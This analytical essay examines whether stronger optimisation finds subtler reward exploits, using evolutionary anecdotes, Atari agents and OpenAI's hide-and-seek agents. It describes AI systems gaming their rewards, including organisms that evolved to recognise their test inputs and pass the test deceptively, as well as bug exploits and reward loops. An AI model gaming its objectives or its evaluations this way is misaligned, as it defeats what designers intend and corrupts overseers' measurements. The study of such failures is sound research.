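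Langdon, in an online bibliography of genetic programming, quotes Sims's view that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". If this is literally true, stronger search can add little, because ordinary search would find the bugs anyway. Repeating Sims's experiments with more or less computing power could test his view. Sims used a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel computer, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes later projects that repeated and in some cases extended his results on standard PCs. But the article also discusses off-the-shelf physics engines, which have their own deficiencies. If a project changes both the computer and the physics engine, any difference in its exploits could come from the new engine's bugs.

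The collections lack figures for effort, and dates are only a rough substitute, which assumes that later researchers had more computing power. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Rogero (2026) describes a progression from simple early exploits to sophisticated recent ones. The early cases include the CoastRunners boat and a simulated body that slid along the ground because of a physics bug.

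Krakovna's list also contains complex early exploits. In an experiment published in 2002, a genetic algorithm was used to configure a circuit to oscillate, that is, to generate its own regular signal. It instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. By contrast, in 2018 a reinforcement learning agent that could change its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal, much as Sims's creatures had 24 years earlier. Two cases don't establish a trend in the other direction, but they show how much the apparent progression depends on which examples are chosen.

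### Exploits that followed a patch

In three of the anecdotes, one exploit followed another on the same project. Each time, the researchers had changed the rules in between.

In the first anecdote, Lehman and colleagues describe what happened when Krčah bred creatures to jump. His *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) proposed a new algorithm for evolving robots' bodies and controllers. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally evolution produced a tall tower that scored highly without moving. For the next experiments, Krčah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then improved their jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few large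 blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air.

The table compares the two scores. The figures for the jumper follow from Krčah's reported sizes, while the 70-centimetre tower and pole are invented.

| Behaviour | First score: centre of gravity | Second score: lowest block |
|---|---|---|
| Small creature that jumps | About 15 cm | 7 cm |
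| Motionless tower, 70 cm tall | 35 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole with a heavy head, 70 cm tall, that somersaults | About 60 cm | Up to about 70 cm |

A somersault adds nothing to the first score, because the pole gets its 60 centimetres by standing still. The second score is zero unless the pole somersaults. The second exploit is subtler because it needs a well-aimed kick and its score looks more like that of a jump, but the change of score made it worthwhile.

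In the second case, William Punch and his colleagues worked with physicists who hoped to find a new carbon structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search looked for the arrangement with the lowest energy under that model. It placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search also found very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues don't name the second law, so it is unclear whether the second exploit was subtler than the first.

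The third case comes from Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, and those that perform certain tasks run faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from this advantage. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. The system removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

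Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They therefore passed the test and replicated quickly elsewhere. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates continued to rise because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

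Such a gamble can succeed because a test reduces a line's expected numbers only once, while its faster growth continues. Suppose performing the task half the time makes a line of organisms grow 10 percent faster per generation than its rivals. The test halves the line's expected numbers, but if no further mutation triggers another test, about eight generations of faster growth make up for the loss. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

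In all three cases, the researchers changed the rules and then searched again, so the second exploit might have appeared under the old rules if they had searched for longer. One way to test this is to ask whether the second exploit would have raised the score any further under the old rules.

A longer search under the first score might have produced taller towers among Krčah's creatures, but nothing in that score would have favoured a somersault. Similarly, while Ofria's test inputs were fixed, an organism that recognised them could pass every time and perform the tasks freely afterwards. Performing the tasks at random was a worse strategy until the new inputs made recognition useless. The objection is harder to dismiss for the carbon search. The second flaw may already have been in the original model, hidden only because placing the atoms on top of one another gave an even lower energy.

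The patch therefore mattered in two of the three cases, but extra search may have mattered too. A timed kick probably takes longer to evolve than a motionless tower, and Lehman and colleagues don't report whether Krčah's second set of experiments was longer or larger than his first. Separating the two effects would require short and long runs with both the old and the new score, a comparison that none of the anecdotes includes. If somersaults appeared in short runs with the new score and never in long runs with the old one, the patch would be responsible. If they appeared only in long runs with the new score, both the patch and the longer search would be necessary.

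Ofria's first exploit is the best evidence here that continued search matters, because it appeared after a delay under unchanged rules. This suggests that a much shorter experiment would have missed it. But the account doesn't include the length of the delay or the number of populations, so it is impossible to tell how much search the exploit required or whether a larger population would have found it sooner.

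In other anecdotes, the search continued after a patch and no one reported a further exploit. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Ellefsen and colleagues stopped the exploit in their experiment by presenting food and poison in random order. In the video game NERO, robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls, and after the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls instead. If further search regularly led to subtler exploits, some should have appeared in these projects too, though the anecdotes would not include any that nobody noticed.

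### Counting the figures for effort

This count covers every anecdote in the two groups in Lehman and colleagues' text that concern gaming, which they call misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging. Everything under one heading is one anecdote. An anecdote counts as recording effort if its text gives a number of generations, a population size or a number of independent runs. Phrases such as "many generations" don't count, nor does the length of a single trial, such as Sims's ten seconds. An anecdote counts as comparing effort if it describes what the same kind of search found on the same problem with more and with less effort.

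There are 11 such anecdotes, five in the first group and six in the second. None includes a measure of search effort or a comparison between different amounts of it. Some headings cover several experiments, but counting each experiment separately gives the same result. The anecdotes give only vague indications of how long the search took. Feldt's controllers appeared "almost immediately", and the program-repair system GenProg found one of its exploits after "several generations".

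The brevity of the anecdotes doesn't fully explain the missing numbers, because Lehman and colleagues give similar numbers elsewhere in the same paper. They mention that Thompson's circuit took 5,000 generations, and that a complex logical function evolved in about half of the populations in an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues. The gaming anecdotes give no comparable frequency.

Two of the 11 come close to a comparison. Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and after they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The modification turned out to have disabled the arm's main motor. The networks had learned to swing the elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, which turned the whole robot by inertia. This is the only ratio of search times in the gaming anecdotes, but it compares two versions of the simulator.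 The arm also reached its target, so it is doubtful that this was gaming.

The other is a lens design by Gagné and colleagues, which is the collection's best support for the claim about stronger search. An earlier paper had used a different kind of optimization and identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. Evolution found a design that outperformed them by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Krakovna and colleagues expected a better optimizer to end up further from anything the designer could use, and this looks like an example. But Lehman and colleagues don't report how many designs either method tried, or whether the earlier designs were practical to build. The two methods may also have explored different kinds of design, so evolution might have found its thick lens with less search than the earlier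 method.

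## The same Atari games under different algorithms and training budgets

Old Atari games come closer to a natural experiment than the anecdotes do, because the games have stayed the same for decades while algorithms have improved and training has grown from tens of millions of frames to billions. Researchers usually train agents on them through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that runs more than 60 of the games. If a later agent finds a new exploit, a richer environment can't be the reason. The observations have changed little too, since most agents still receive the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

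The proxy reward is the game score. Nobody has written down a true reward, but completing levels is a fair substitute in many of the games. The main weakness of the comparison is that researchers have often changed environment settings, such as episode length, along with the algorithm.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a round by landing on all of them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with two evolution strategies, which randomly perturb a neural network's parameters and use the resulting scores to update it. Their "canonical" strategy uses a method from the 1970s. In each generation, it makes 798 noisy copies of a network with about 1.7 million parameters, runs each copy for one episode, and averages the 50 best to form the next network. The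 other strategy, which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017, uses the ranks of all 798 scores to estimate which parameter changes would improve the network.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran each strategy three times per game, each time on 400 processors for ten hours. They label the results "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed half the time. They also saved each run's policy after a fifth of its training or a billion frames, whichever came first, and labelled it "1 hour". They tested every policy by playing the game 30 times, starting each time with a random delay of up to 30 idle moves. The table lists each policy's average Q\*bert score from best to worst, so a score in the top row and the one below it may come from different runs.

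| Training | OpenAI strategy | Canonical strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 |
| 5 hours | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |

The average score of 263,242 comes from a bug. After completing the first round, the agent jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game doesn't advance to the second round, the platforms start to blink, and the agent gains nearly a million points before the episode runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens. The trick worked in only 8 of the 30 test games, although they all used the same network and differed only in the opening delay. Eight games worth about 980,000 points each would account for nearly all of the average.

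The canonical strategy also found a way to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy to its death. The agent collects some points, stops trying to complete the level and waits until the enemy is right beside it. It then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill is worth enough points to earn an extra life, so it can keep repeating the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present this as a result of the 5-hour training, but they don't say which run produced it, what it scored, or whether that run's 1-hour policy already did the same.

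The evidence for the blinking-platform bug is better. Each 1-hour policy got exactly the same score in all 30 of its test games, and no score exceeded 8,275, so none of those 180 games triggered the bug. At least one run therefore learned a large exploit between the first and fifth hours, with the game, reward and algorithm unchanged. The exploit is subtle in that it needs a rare sequence of actions, but its effect on the score is obvious.

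However, three runs of each strategy are too few to estimate how often this happens. If the two strategies were equally likely to find the bug in 5 hours, and exactly one of the six runs found it, there would be a 50 percent chance that this run used the canonical strategy, giving one in three against none in three. If the true rates were one in three and one in thirty, an experimenter would need roughly 25 runs of each strategy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 1-hour and 5-hour results come from the same runs, so they aren't separate samples.

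Even a reliable difference between the two strategies would be weak evidence about search strength, because neither is clearly stronger. Across 24 comparisons on the eight games, the canonical strategy scored significantly higher in nine and significantly lower in seven.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also varied the parent population, which is the number of copies that the canonical strategy combines after each generation. They tried 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400, with three runs for each size on each game, and found that the best size differed between games. This changed how selective the strategy was rather than how much it searched, since every setting tried 798 copies per generation. They reported only scores for this experiment, and a high score in Q\*bert could come from the bug, from farming the enemy or from good play. A description of what the agent did in each of the 18 Q\*bert runs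 would have given a much better estimate of how common the exploits are.

In some other games, agents usually got stuck in a local optimum. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, most agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The canonical evolution strategy improved significantly between 1 and 5 hours of training in 16 of 24 cases, though the same increase also led one agent to a spectacular bug.

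### Loops of small rewards

Reinforcement learning agents on Atari can also get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop, as the CoastRunners boat did in its lagoon. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN on 61 games for 200 million frames each. Rainbow combines six improvements to DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and Rainbow-IQN is a stronger version of Rainbow. Their agents fell into such loops on five games. In Bank Heist, for instance, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent kept collecting the same one until time ran out.

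The table shows how Rainbow-IQN's scores on these games developed, next to random play, a human beginner and the human world record. Elevator Action has no human scores.

| Game | Random | Beginner | 10M frames | 50M | 100M | 200M | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 756 | 1,325 | 1,402 | 1,412 | 82,058 |
| Elevator Action | 4,387 | – | 2 | 0 | 43,490 | 77,010 | – |
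| Kangaroo | 54 | 3,035 | 1,740 | 4,416 | 7,088 | 9,567 | 1,424,600 |
| Krull | 1,567 | 2,666 | 6,780 | 8,804 | 9,132 | 9,410 | 104,100 |
| Tutankham | 16 | 168 | 129 | 178 | 284 | 288 | 5,384 |

Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which scored more than human players, these looping agents beat beginners but fall far short of the world records. On the four games that have a world record, they get between 0.7 and 7.6 percent of the way from a random player's score to the record. Far more points were available, so these loops look like local optima in game score, and better search should help an agent leave them.

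Toromanoff and colleagues say that the agents found their loops quickly. This is consistent with Bank Heist, where the score had nearly stopped rising after 50 million frames. But in Elevator Action the agent still scored zero at that point, worse than random play, so it must have found its loop later, with more training. Even a poor loop, then, isn't always a result of weak search.

Rainbow-IQN, the better algorithm, did not clearly escape the loops. It scored higher than Rainbow on Krull and Tutankham but lower on the other three games. On Krull it doubled the score, from 4,697 to 9,410, which might mean that it left the loop, found a higher-scoring one or went round the old one faster. Toromanoff and colleagues don't separate the two algorithms when they describe the loops. On three other games, they also tried a much stronger search, in which ten copies of the agent gathered a total of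 about 1.2 billion frames of experience in parallel. The score on Asterix rose from 28,015 to 274,491, and they suggest that more varied experience may keep an agent out of local optima. They didn't run this search on the five looping games, so their results don't show whether it would also break a loop.

Later, stronger agents such as R2D2, Agent57 and MuZero have also played Atari games. A much higher score from one of them on Bank Heist would suggest that it had left the loop, but wouldn't prove it. An agent with ten times the points might be robbing banks on many levels or collecting the same bonus ten times as often. To find out which, someone would have to record the levels it reaches or watch it play.

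Comparing scores at different time limits helps reveal endless loops, because a loop earns points in proportion to playing time. On Elevator Action, Rainbow-IQN scored 12,455 in five minutes and 77,010 in thirty, about six times as much. On the other four games, its score was the same at both limits, so its games ended within five minutes, whatever the agent was repeating.

In Q\*bert, Rainbow averaged 26,116 points in five minutes and 26,172 in thirty, and Rainbow-IQN averaged 18,736 at both limits. Both agents scored higher than any of the evolution strategies' runs did without the bug. Their scores barely changed with more time, so there is no sign of an endless loop. The averages are also too low for million-point games to have been more than very rare. Two agents that played Q\*bert well therefore seem to have missed both exploits. This is only weak evidence against a simple rule that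 better optimizers find more bugs, because each algorithm was run once. Even if a third of such runs found the bug, two runs would both miss it 44 percent of the time.

### Exploits deep inside Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a much harder game to explore. Each level is a maze of 24 rooms with traps and doors that need keys, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. An agent can't exploit a bug in a room it never enters. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar situations had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same kind of agent without the bonus had seen two.

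In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent using a recording of one human game. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the starting point a little further back whenever it could match the human's score from there. This made exploration far easier, because the agent had to discover only a short stretch at a time. After about 50 billion frames it scored 74,500, against 71,500 for the demonstration. At one point it took a different route from the human by using a key that had reappeared after a long wait. Salimans and Chen hadn't known that keys could reappear, but they call this a feature of the game. Using the key also helped the agent progress, so this isn't a clear case of gaming, although people often list the agent among those that exploited the game.

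*Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) describes other agents, which learned partly from 14 recordings of expert play and did find an unreported bug. They exploited it in some test games to score over 100,000 points, with a maximum of 804,900. The reported averages exclude these games.

The only good count comes from Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues' *Go-Explore* (2019). Their algorithm keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeatedly picks one, restores the game to that moment, takes random actions and archives any new situations. If it finds a higher-scoring route to a known situation, it replaces the old route. They ran it 100 times for 1.2 billion frames, and 57 runs completed the first level.

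In 51 of those 57 runs, the highest-scoring route used a bug called the "treasure room curse". The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. A specific sequence of actions keeps the player there indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each continue to appear.

This supports the idea that weak search can't reach some exploits. Ecoffet and colleagues report that earlier algorithms without exploration bonuses scored at most 2,500 and never completed the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames of training. The best algorithms with bonuses averaged about 11,500, and one completed the level in a tenth of its runs. Once a search could complete the level, the exploit occurred 89 percent of the time.

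But missing the exploit didn't make the weaker algorithms better at the intended task. They got stuck much earlier, whereas an agent trapped in the treasure room has crossed the whole first level. So this case contradicts the stronger part of the claim by Krakovna and colleagues, that a poorer algorithm ends up closer to what the designer wanted.

The 89 percent describes the best route that a run discovered, so a single success anywhere in 1.2 billion frames was enough. It isn't the share of trained policies that would use the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the affected routes before training policies on the rest, and those policies completed the first level in 99.8 percent of test games.

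In *First return, then explore* (2020), agents trained with a later version of the algorithm learned a different kind of behaviour. They died on purpose, because dying cost them no points and could take them past a hazard or back to a room's entrance more quickly. These deaths exposed the agents to a bug in the emulated game that stops a player on their last life from reaching the next level, so the researchers ended these agents' episodes at the first death.

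The most recent case is the best candidate for a subtler exploit found by a stronger search. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) ran many copies of the game in parallel with random actions. At short intervals, their method replaced copies in which the player had died with duplicates of the copy with the most points, breaking ties in favour of unfamiliar situations. It reached high scores with far fewer frames than Go-Explore.

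It also found a previously undocumented bug in a game that researchers had studied intensively for years. In the middle room of each level, the player can jump from a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. A player who touches the platform while carrying a key loses the key and gains points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick forever without leaving the level. Mhammedi and Cohan blocked this with a hand-written rule that detects the room and the jump on screen and treats the reward as a death.

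This exploit takes a long chain of actions for each reward, which fits the prediction that stronger search finds subtler exploits. But nobody knows whether earlier methods missed it. Go-Explore might have found it but scored in the treasure room instead, where the gems give points without any walking. Mhammedi and Cohan describe the bug but don't say how many runs found it.

They came close to a controlled comparison. They weakened their search in several ways on this same game, with eight runs of each version in the main tests. Without the preference for unfamiliar situations, for example, the search failed to complete even the first level. But they reported scores, and the bug was presumably blocked throughout. Repeating these tests without the rule that blocks the bug, and counting the runs that find it, would measure how much finding the bug depends on search strength.

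Some of their final policies also waited for the first room's key to reappear instead of walking to distant keys, and so completed some levels faster. Like Salimans and Chen, they regard this as legitimate play and point out that certain levels can't be completed without it.

### What changed besides the algorithm

An agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes something other than the game score. In Bowling, Toromanoff and colleagues explain, ten strikes in a row would earn a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking the pins over one by one earns 1 each time. Their agent learned to avoid strikes. It scored about 30 after both 10 million and 200 million frames, while a human beginner scores 161.

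Better search wouldn't fix this, because the agent is doing well on the reward it receives. The same may be true of some of the loops. In Kangaroo, reaching the next level may bring a large reward, but after clipping it is worth no more than another small bonus. So the looping agents may have been stuck in a local optimum, or they may have found a good solution to the clipped game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and their best Space Invaders agent learned to hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared.

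The exploits an agent can learn also depend on when training episodes end. In the original work on DQN and Rainbow, each training episode ended when the agent lost its first life. Under that rule, no agent could learn to farm the enemy in Q\*bert, however strong its search, because the jump off the pyramid would end the episode before the extra life arrived. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue across lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning several of them.

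The time limit on an episode affects which behaviour scores highest. For example, a loop might earn 50 points every ten seconds in a game where playing through the levels earns 5,000 in total. In a five-minute episode the loop earns 1,500 points, so a search that compares total scores should select playing through the levels. In a thirty-minute episode the loop earns 9,000, so the search should select the loop. Atari researchers have used limits of five minutes, thirty minutes and no fixed limit, so a later agent may loop more only because its episodes last longer.

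Many researchers now also add "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, typically 25 percent of the time. Salimans and Chen's agent dropped from 74,500 points to about 10,000 when they tested it this way. Sticky actions especially disrupt exploits that depend on timing. If a trick needs ten precisely timed changes of action, all ten go through only 5.6 percent of the time, and if it needs twenty, all go through only 0.3 percent of the time. Toromanoff and colleagues used sticky actions, while Chrabaszcz and colleagues varied only the delay at the start, which could explain why only Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents found the bug in Q\*bert.

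Go-Explore found the treasure room curse in a version of the game with no randomness. Mhammedi and Cohan kept the randomness of sticky actions, but their method saves the game after each stretch of at most 20 steps that the player survives, so each stretch has to succeed only once. Both searches can restore earlier moments of a game, which the agents on Q\*bert and Bank Heist could not do. That ability makes a search stronger, but it is also a different kind of access to the game, and nobody has measured how much of the difference in exploits it accounts for.

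Finally, scores can mislead. Some games' counters roll over at a million, which the emulator registers as a loss of a million points. On Asterix, Toromanoff and colleagues saw scores climb to a million and then collapse to apparently random values, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points can be recorded as scoring 50,000, far below a weaker agent that earns 950,000. *First return, then explore* had to patch the same fault in Montezuma's Revenge. Without the patch, an agent that collected gems in the treasure room would lose its whole gain on reaching a million points, so even an endless exploit could earn only a limited score.

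## How exploits appear in the course of a single run

A researcher who follows a whole run can see the order in which behaviours appear and roughly how much training preceded each. The task, the algorithm and usually the score stay the same throughout. If an exploit first shows up after 400 million games, a run of the same kind that stopped after 200 million would probably have missed it.

One run can't show whether a different searcher, such as a larger population or a better algorithm, would have found the same exploit or found it sooner. An exploit that appears late may have been hard to find, or it may have brought no reward until some other behaviour changed, such as an opponent's defence. The recorded date is when somebody noticed the exploit, which may have first appeared earlier.

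### Thompson's evolved circuit

There is an unusually full account of the run that produced the electronic circuit that Krakovna lists as gaming and Lehman and colleagues treat as a legitimate surprise. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. It could use 100 cells and had no clock or other timing device. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible.

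Thompson started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. In every generation, he loaded each configuration onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of two different tones, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 places went to offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each. Over 5,000 generations he ran roughly 250,000 tests, which took two to three weeks at about five seconds per test.

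Evolution had already exploited a flaw in an earlier version of the score. A circuit that passes its input straight to its output has the same average voltage for both tones, so it should score zero. But the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The correction Thompson later applied implies that the readings differed by about 0.7 percent, which was enough to make these useless circuits a local optimum that the search couldn't leave. Before the main run, Thompson rescaled the readings so that these circuits scored zero.

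| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, still a copy of the 10 kHz tone |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Correct except for rapid glitches during the 10 kHz tone |
| 3,500 | Correct except for infrequent spikes |
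| 4,100 | No visible faults |

The circuit is famous because it depended on parts that seemed to have no role. Thompson fixed the final circuit's cells at constant values one after another, keeping each change that did no harm, until 32 working cells remained. Some of them had no wired path to the output. One of these did not send the result of its logic function anywhere, yet fixing that cell severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

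He ran this test only on the final circuit, so his account can't show when the dependence began. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test on the best circuit from, say, every hundredth generation.

The account dates a related departure from digital design to generation 220. The ripple in that generation was faster than the cells can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage wavered slightly below its normal high level. The chip was therefore already behaving as an analogue device in the first 5 percent of the run, when the best circuit still couldn't do the task. It is unclear whether the ripple contributed to the eventual solution, but physical quirks appeared before evolution had tried all the orthodox designs.

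Whether the circuit was gaming the score depends on Thompson's intent, and he wanted evolution to use the physics of the chip freely. The drawback was that the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, although another member of the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there. The original circuit also worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during evolution, but made small errors at 23.5 and 43 °C. The score did not reward portability, but someone who needed a circuit for mass production would consider the lack of it a failure.

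### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) followed a far larger search in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, training agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can grab and move objects, or lock them in place so that only their own team can unlock them. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers can't move and nobody earns reward. After that, the hiders earn 1 point per step if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward.

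The agents learn by playing against each other (self-play), so both teams improve together. The reward gives no points for touching boxes or ramps, but six strategies appeared one after another.

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a shelter from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into the shelter with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
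| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Not reported |

Box surfing is the one strategy in the table that clearly exploits the simulator. The seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it and rides it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final stage.

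The exploit is subtle in that it needs a long and specific chain of actions, and it appeared only after about 91 billion time steps. A run stopped at 300 million games would have shown no sign of it. Since the rules and the algorithm hadn't changed, this is good evidence for the first part of the claim by Krakovna and colleagues, that weak search misses some exploits.

But the 380 million games overstate how hard box surfing was to find. While ramps were available, a seeker could use one to climb into the shelter, so surfing gave it no advantage. Surfing became useful when the hiders locked the ramps away, so the search for it took at most about 270 million games. Locking the ramps had the same effect as the patches in Krčah's and Ofria's experiments, except that an opponent made the change instead of a researcher. Researchers could measure directly how hard surfing is to find by keeping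 a fixed set of ramp-locking hiders and training new seekers against them with more and less search. Baker and colleagues don't report such a test.

The harm done by the exploit is also hard to measure. In a game where one team's gain is the other's loss, average reward doesn't measure whether play is improving, and Baker and colleagues defined no separate true reward. They note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after the hiders had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

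Packt's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents*, a news article about the project, lists three other exploits that appeared while the team was building the environment. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. The final version deducts 10 points from an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square. Hiders also exploited the simulated contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air. Neither Packt nor Baker and colleagues give the training time for any of these exploits, so they can't be placed in the sequence, and "in rare cases" is the only indication of how often one occurred.

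### The effect of batch size

Baker and colleagues also varied batch size, one measure of search strength, on its own. Batch size is the amount of experience the algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the policy. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which actions led to reward. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps, the agents needed 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy, locking the ramps. With a batch of 32,000, they needed more hours but only slightly more games.

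With batch sizes of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached that stage. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, a blog post on the same work, adds that this was within an allotted number of games, so the smaller batches may only have been slower. The difference between 32,000 and 16,000 still suggests a threshold, where a little less search prevents a whole stage of behaviour instead of just delaying it.

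The comparison stopped at ramp locking, which is legitimate play, so it doesn't show how batch size affects box surfing. The small-batch runs are very unlikely to have surfed within their allotted games, because their hiders never created the situation in which surfing helps. But those runs also missed a legitimate defence, much as the weaker algorithms on Montezuma's Revenge missed both the treasure room and the rest of the first level.

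Information available during training made a similar difference. The algorithm uses a second network, discarded after training, that estimates future reward. This network normally sees the whole play area, including what is hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what an agent can see, training with the same computing budget never progressed beyond the seekers' use of ramps. Someone who compared only the final behaviours could mistake this difference for an effect of stronger search.

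### Self-play or a richer world

The hide-and-seek results have two obvious explanations. Self-play puts constant pressure on the agents, and the environment contains many things to exploit, including boxes to stand on, ramps to climb, locks, and flaws in the physics engine.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously by comparing reward hacking with software bugs. Larger programs are more likely to contain bugs, and a more complicated agent with more available strategies is more likely to have some workable way of hacking its reward. Suppose the designers of a simulator have a 1 percent chance of mishandling the interaction between any two kinds of object. Five kinds of object form 10 pairs, which gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one flaw. Twenty kinds form 190 pairs, and the chance rises to 85 percent. A richer world can therefore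 contain more exploits for a search of the same strength to find, although each may be harder to reach because there is more to explore.

Baker and colleagues tested the role of the environment by removing parts of its variety while keeping the batch size constant.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
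| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Three pairs of rows differ only in whether there are walls. In each pair, all six strategies appeared with walls, and box surfing did not appear without them. Both rows in each pair used self-play and the same algorithm, so self-play alone wasn't enough to produce box surfing. Reducing the teams to one player each did not change the number of strategies with walls, but cut it from four to two without them.

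This is the only test in the hide-and-seek work that removes part of the world and records whether the exploit still appears. The results are less clear than they look. Surfing needs only a box and a ramp, so the flaw in the physics was presumably still there without walls. Walls may matter because they make shelters easier to build, which starts the sequence of attack and defence that ends in surfing. Random walls also make every game different. Baker and colleagues don't say how many runs each row represents or how long they lasted, so some runs might have got further with more training.

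The opposite test would keep the world and remove self-play, for instance by training seekers against hiders that never change. Baker and colleagues did train agents without opponents, but they rewarded these agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, so both the reward and the self-play changed. A later project, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), added drone-like flight, used different algorithms for the two teams and introduced a planned sequence of lessons, so its results can't be used to separate the two explanations either.

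A side experiment by Baker and colleagues shows more clearly how a rule change affects the amount of search an exploit needs. In it, hiders protect 50 pieces of food, and seekers earn 3 points for each piece they collect. During the preparation phase, when the seekers can't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to learn to build a large fort around the food. Trapping the seekers counts as specification gaming, though one could also call it clever play.

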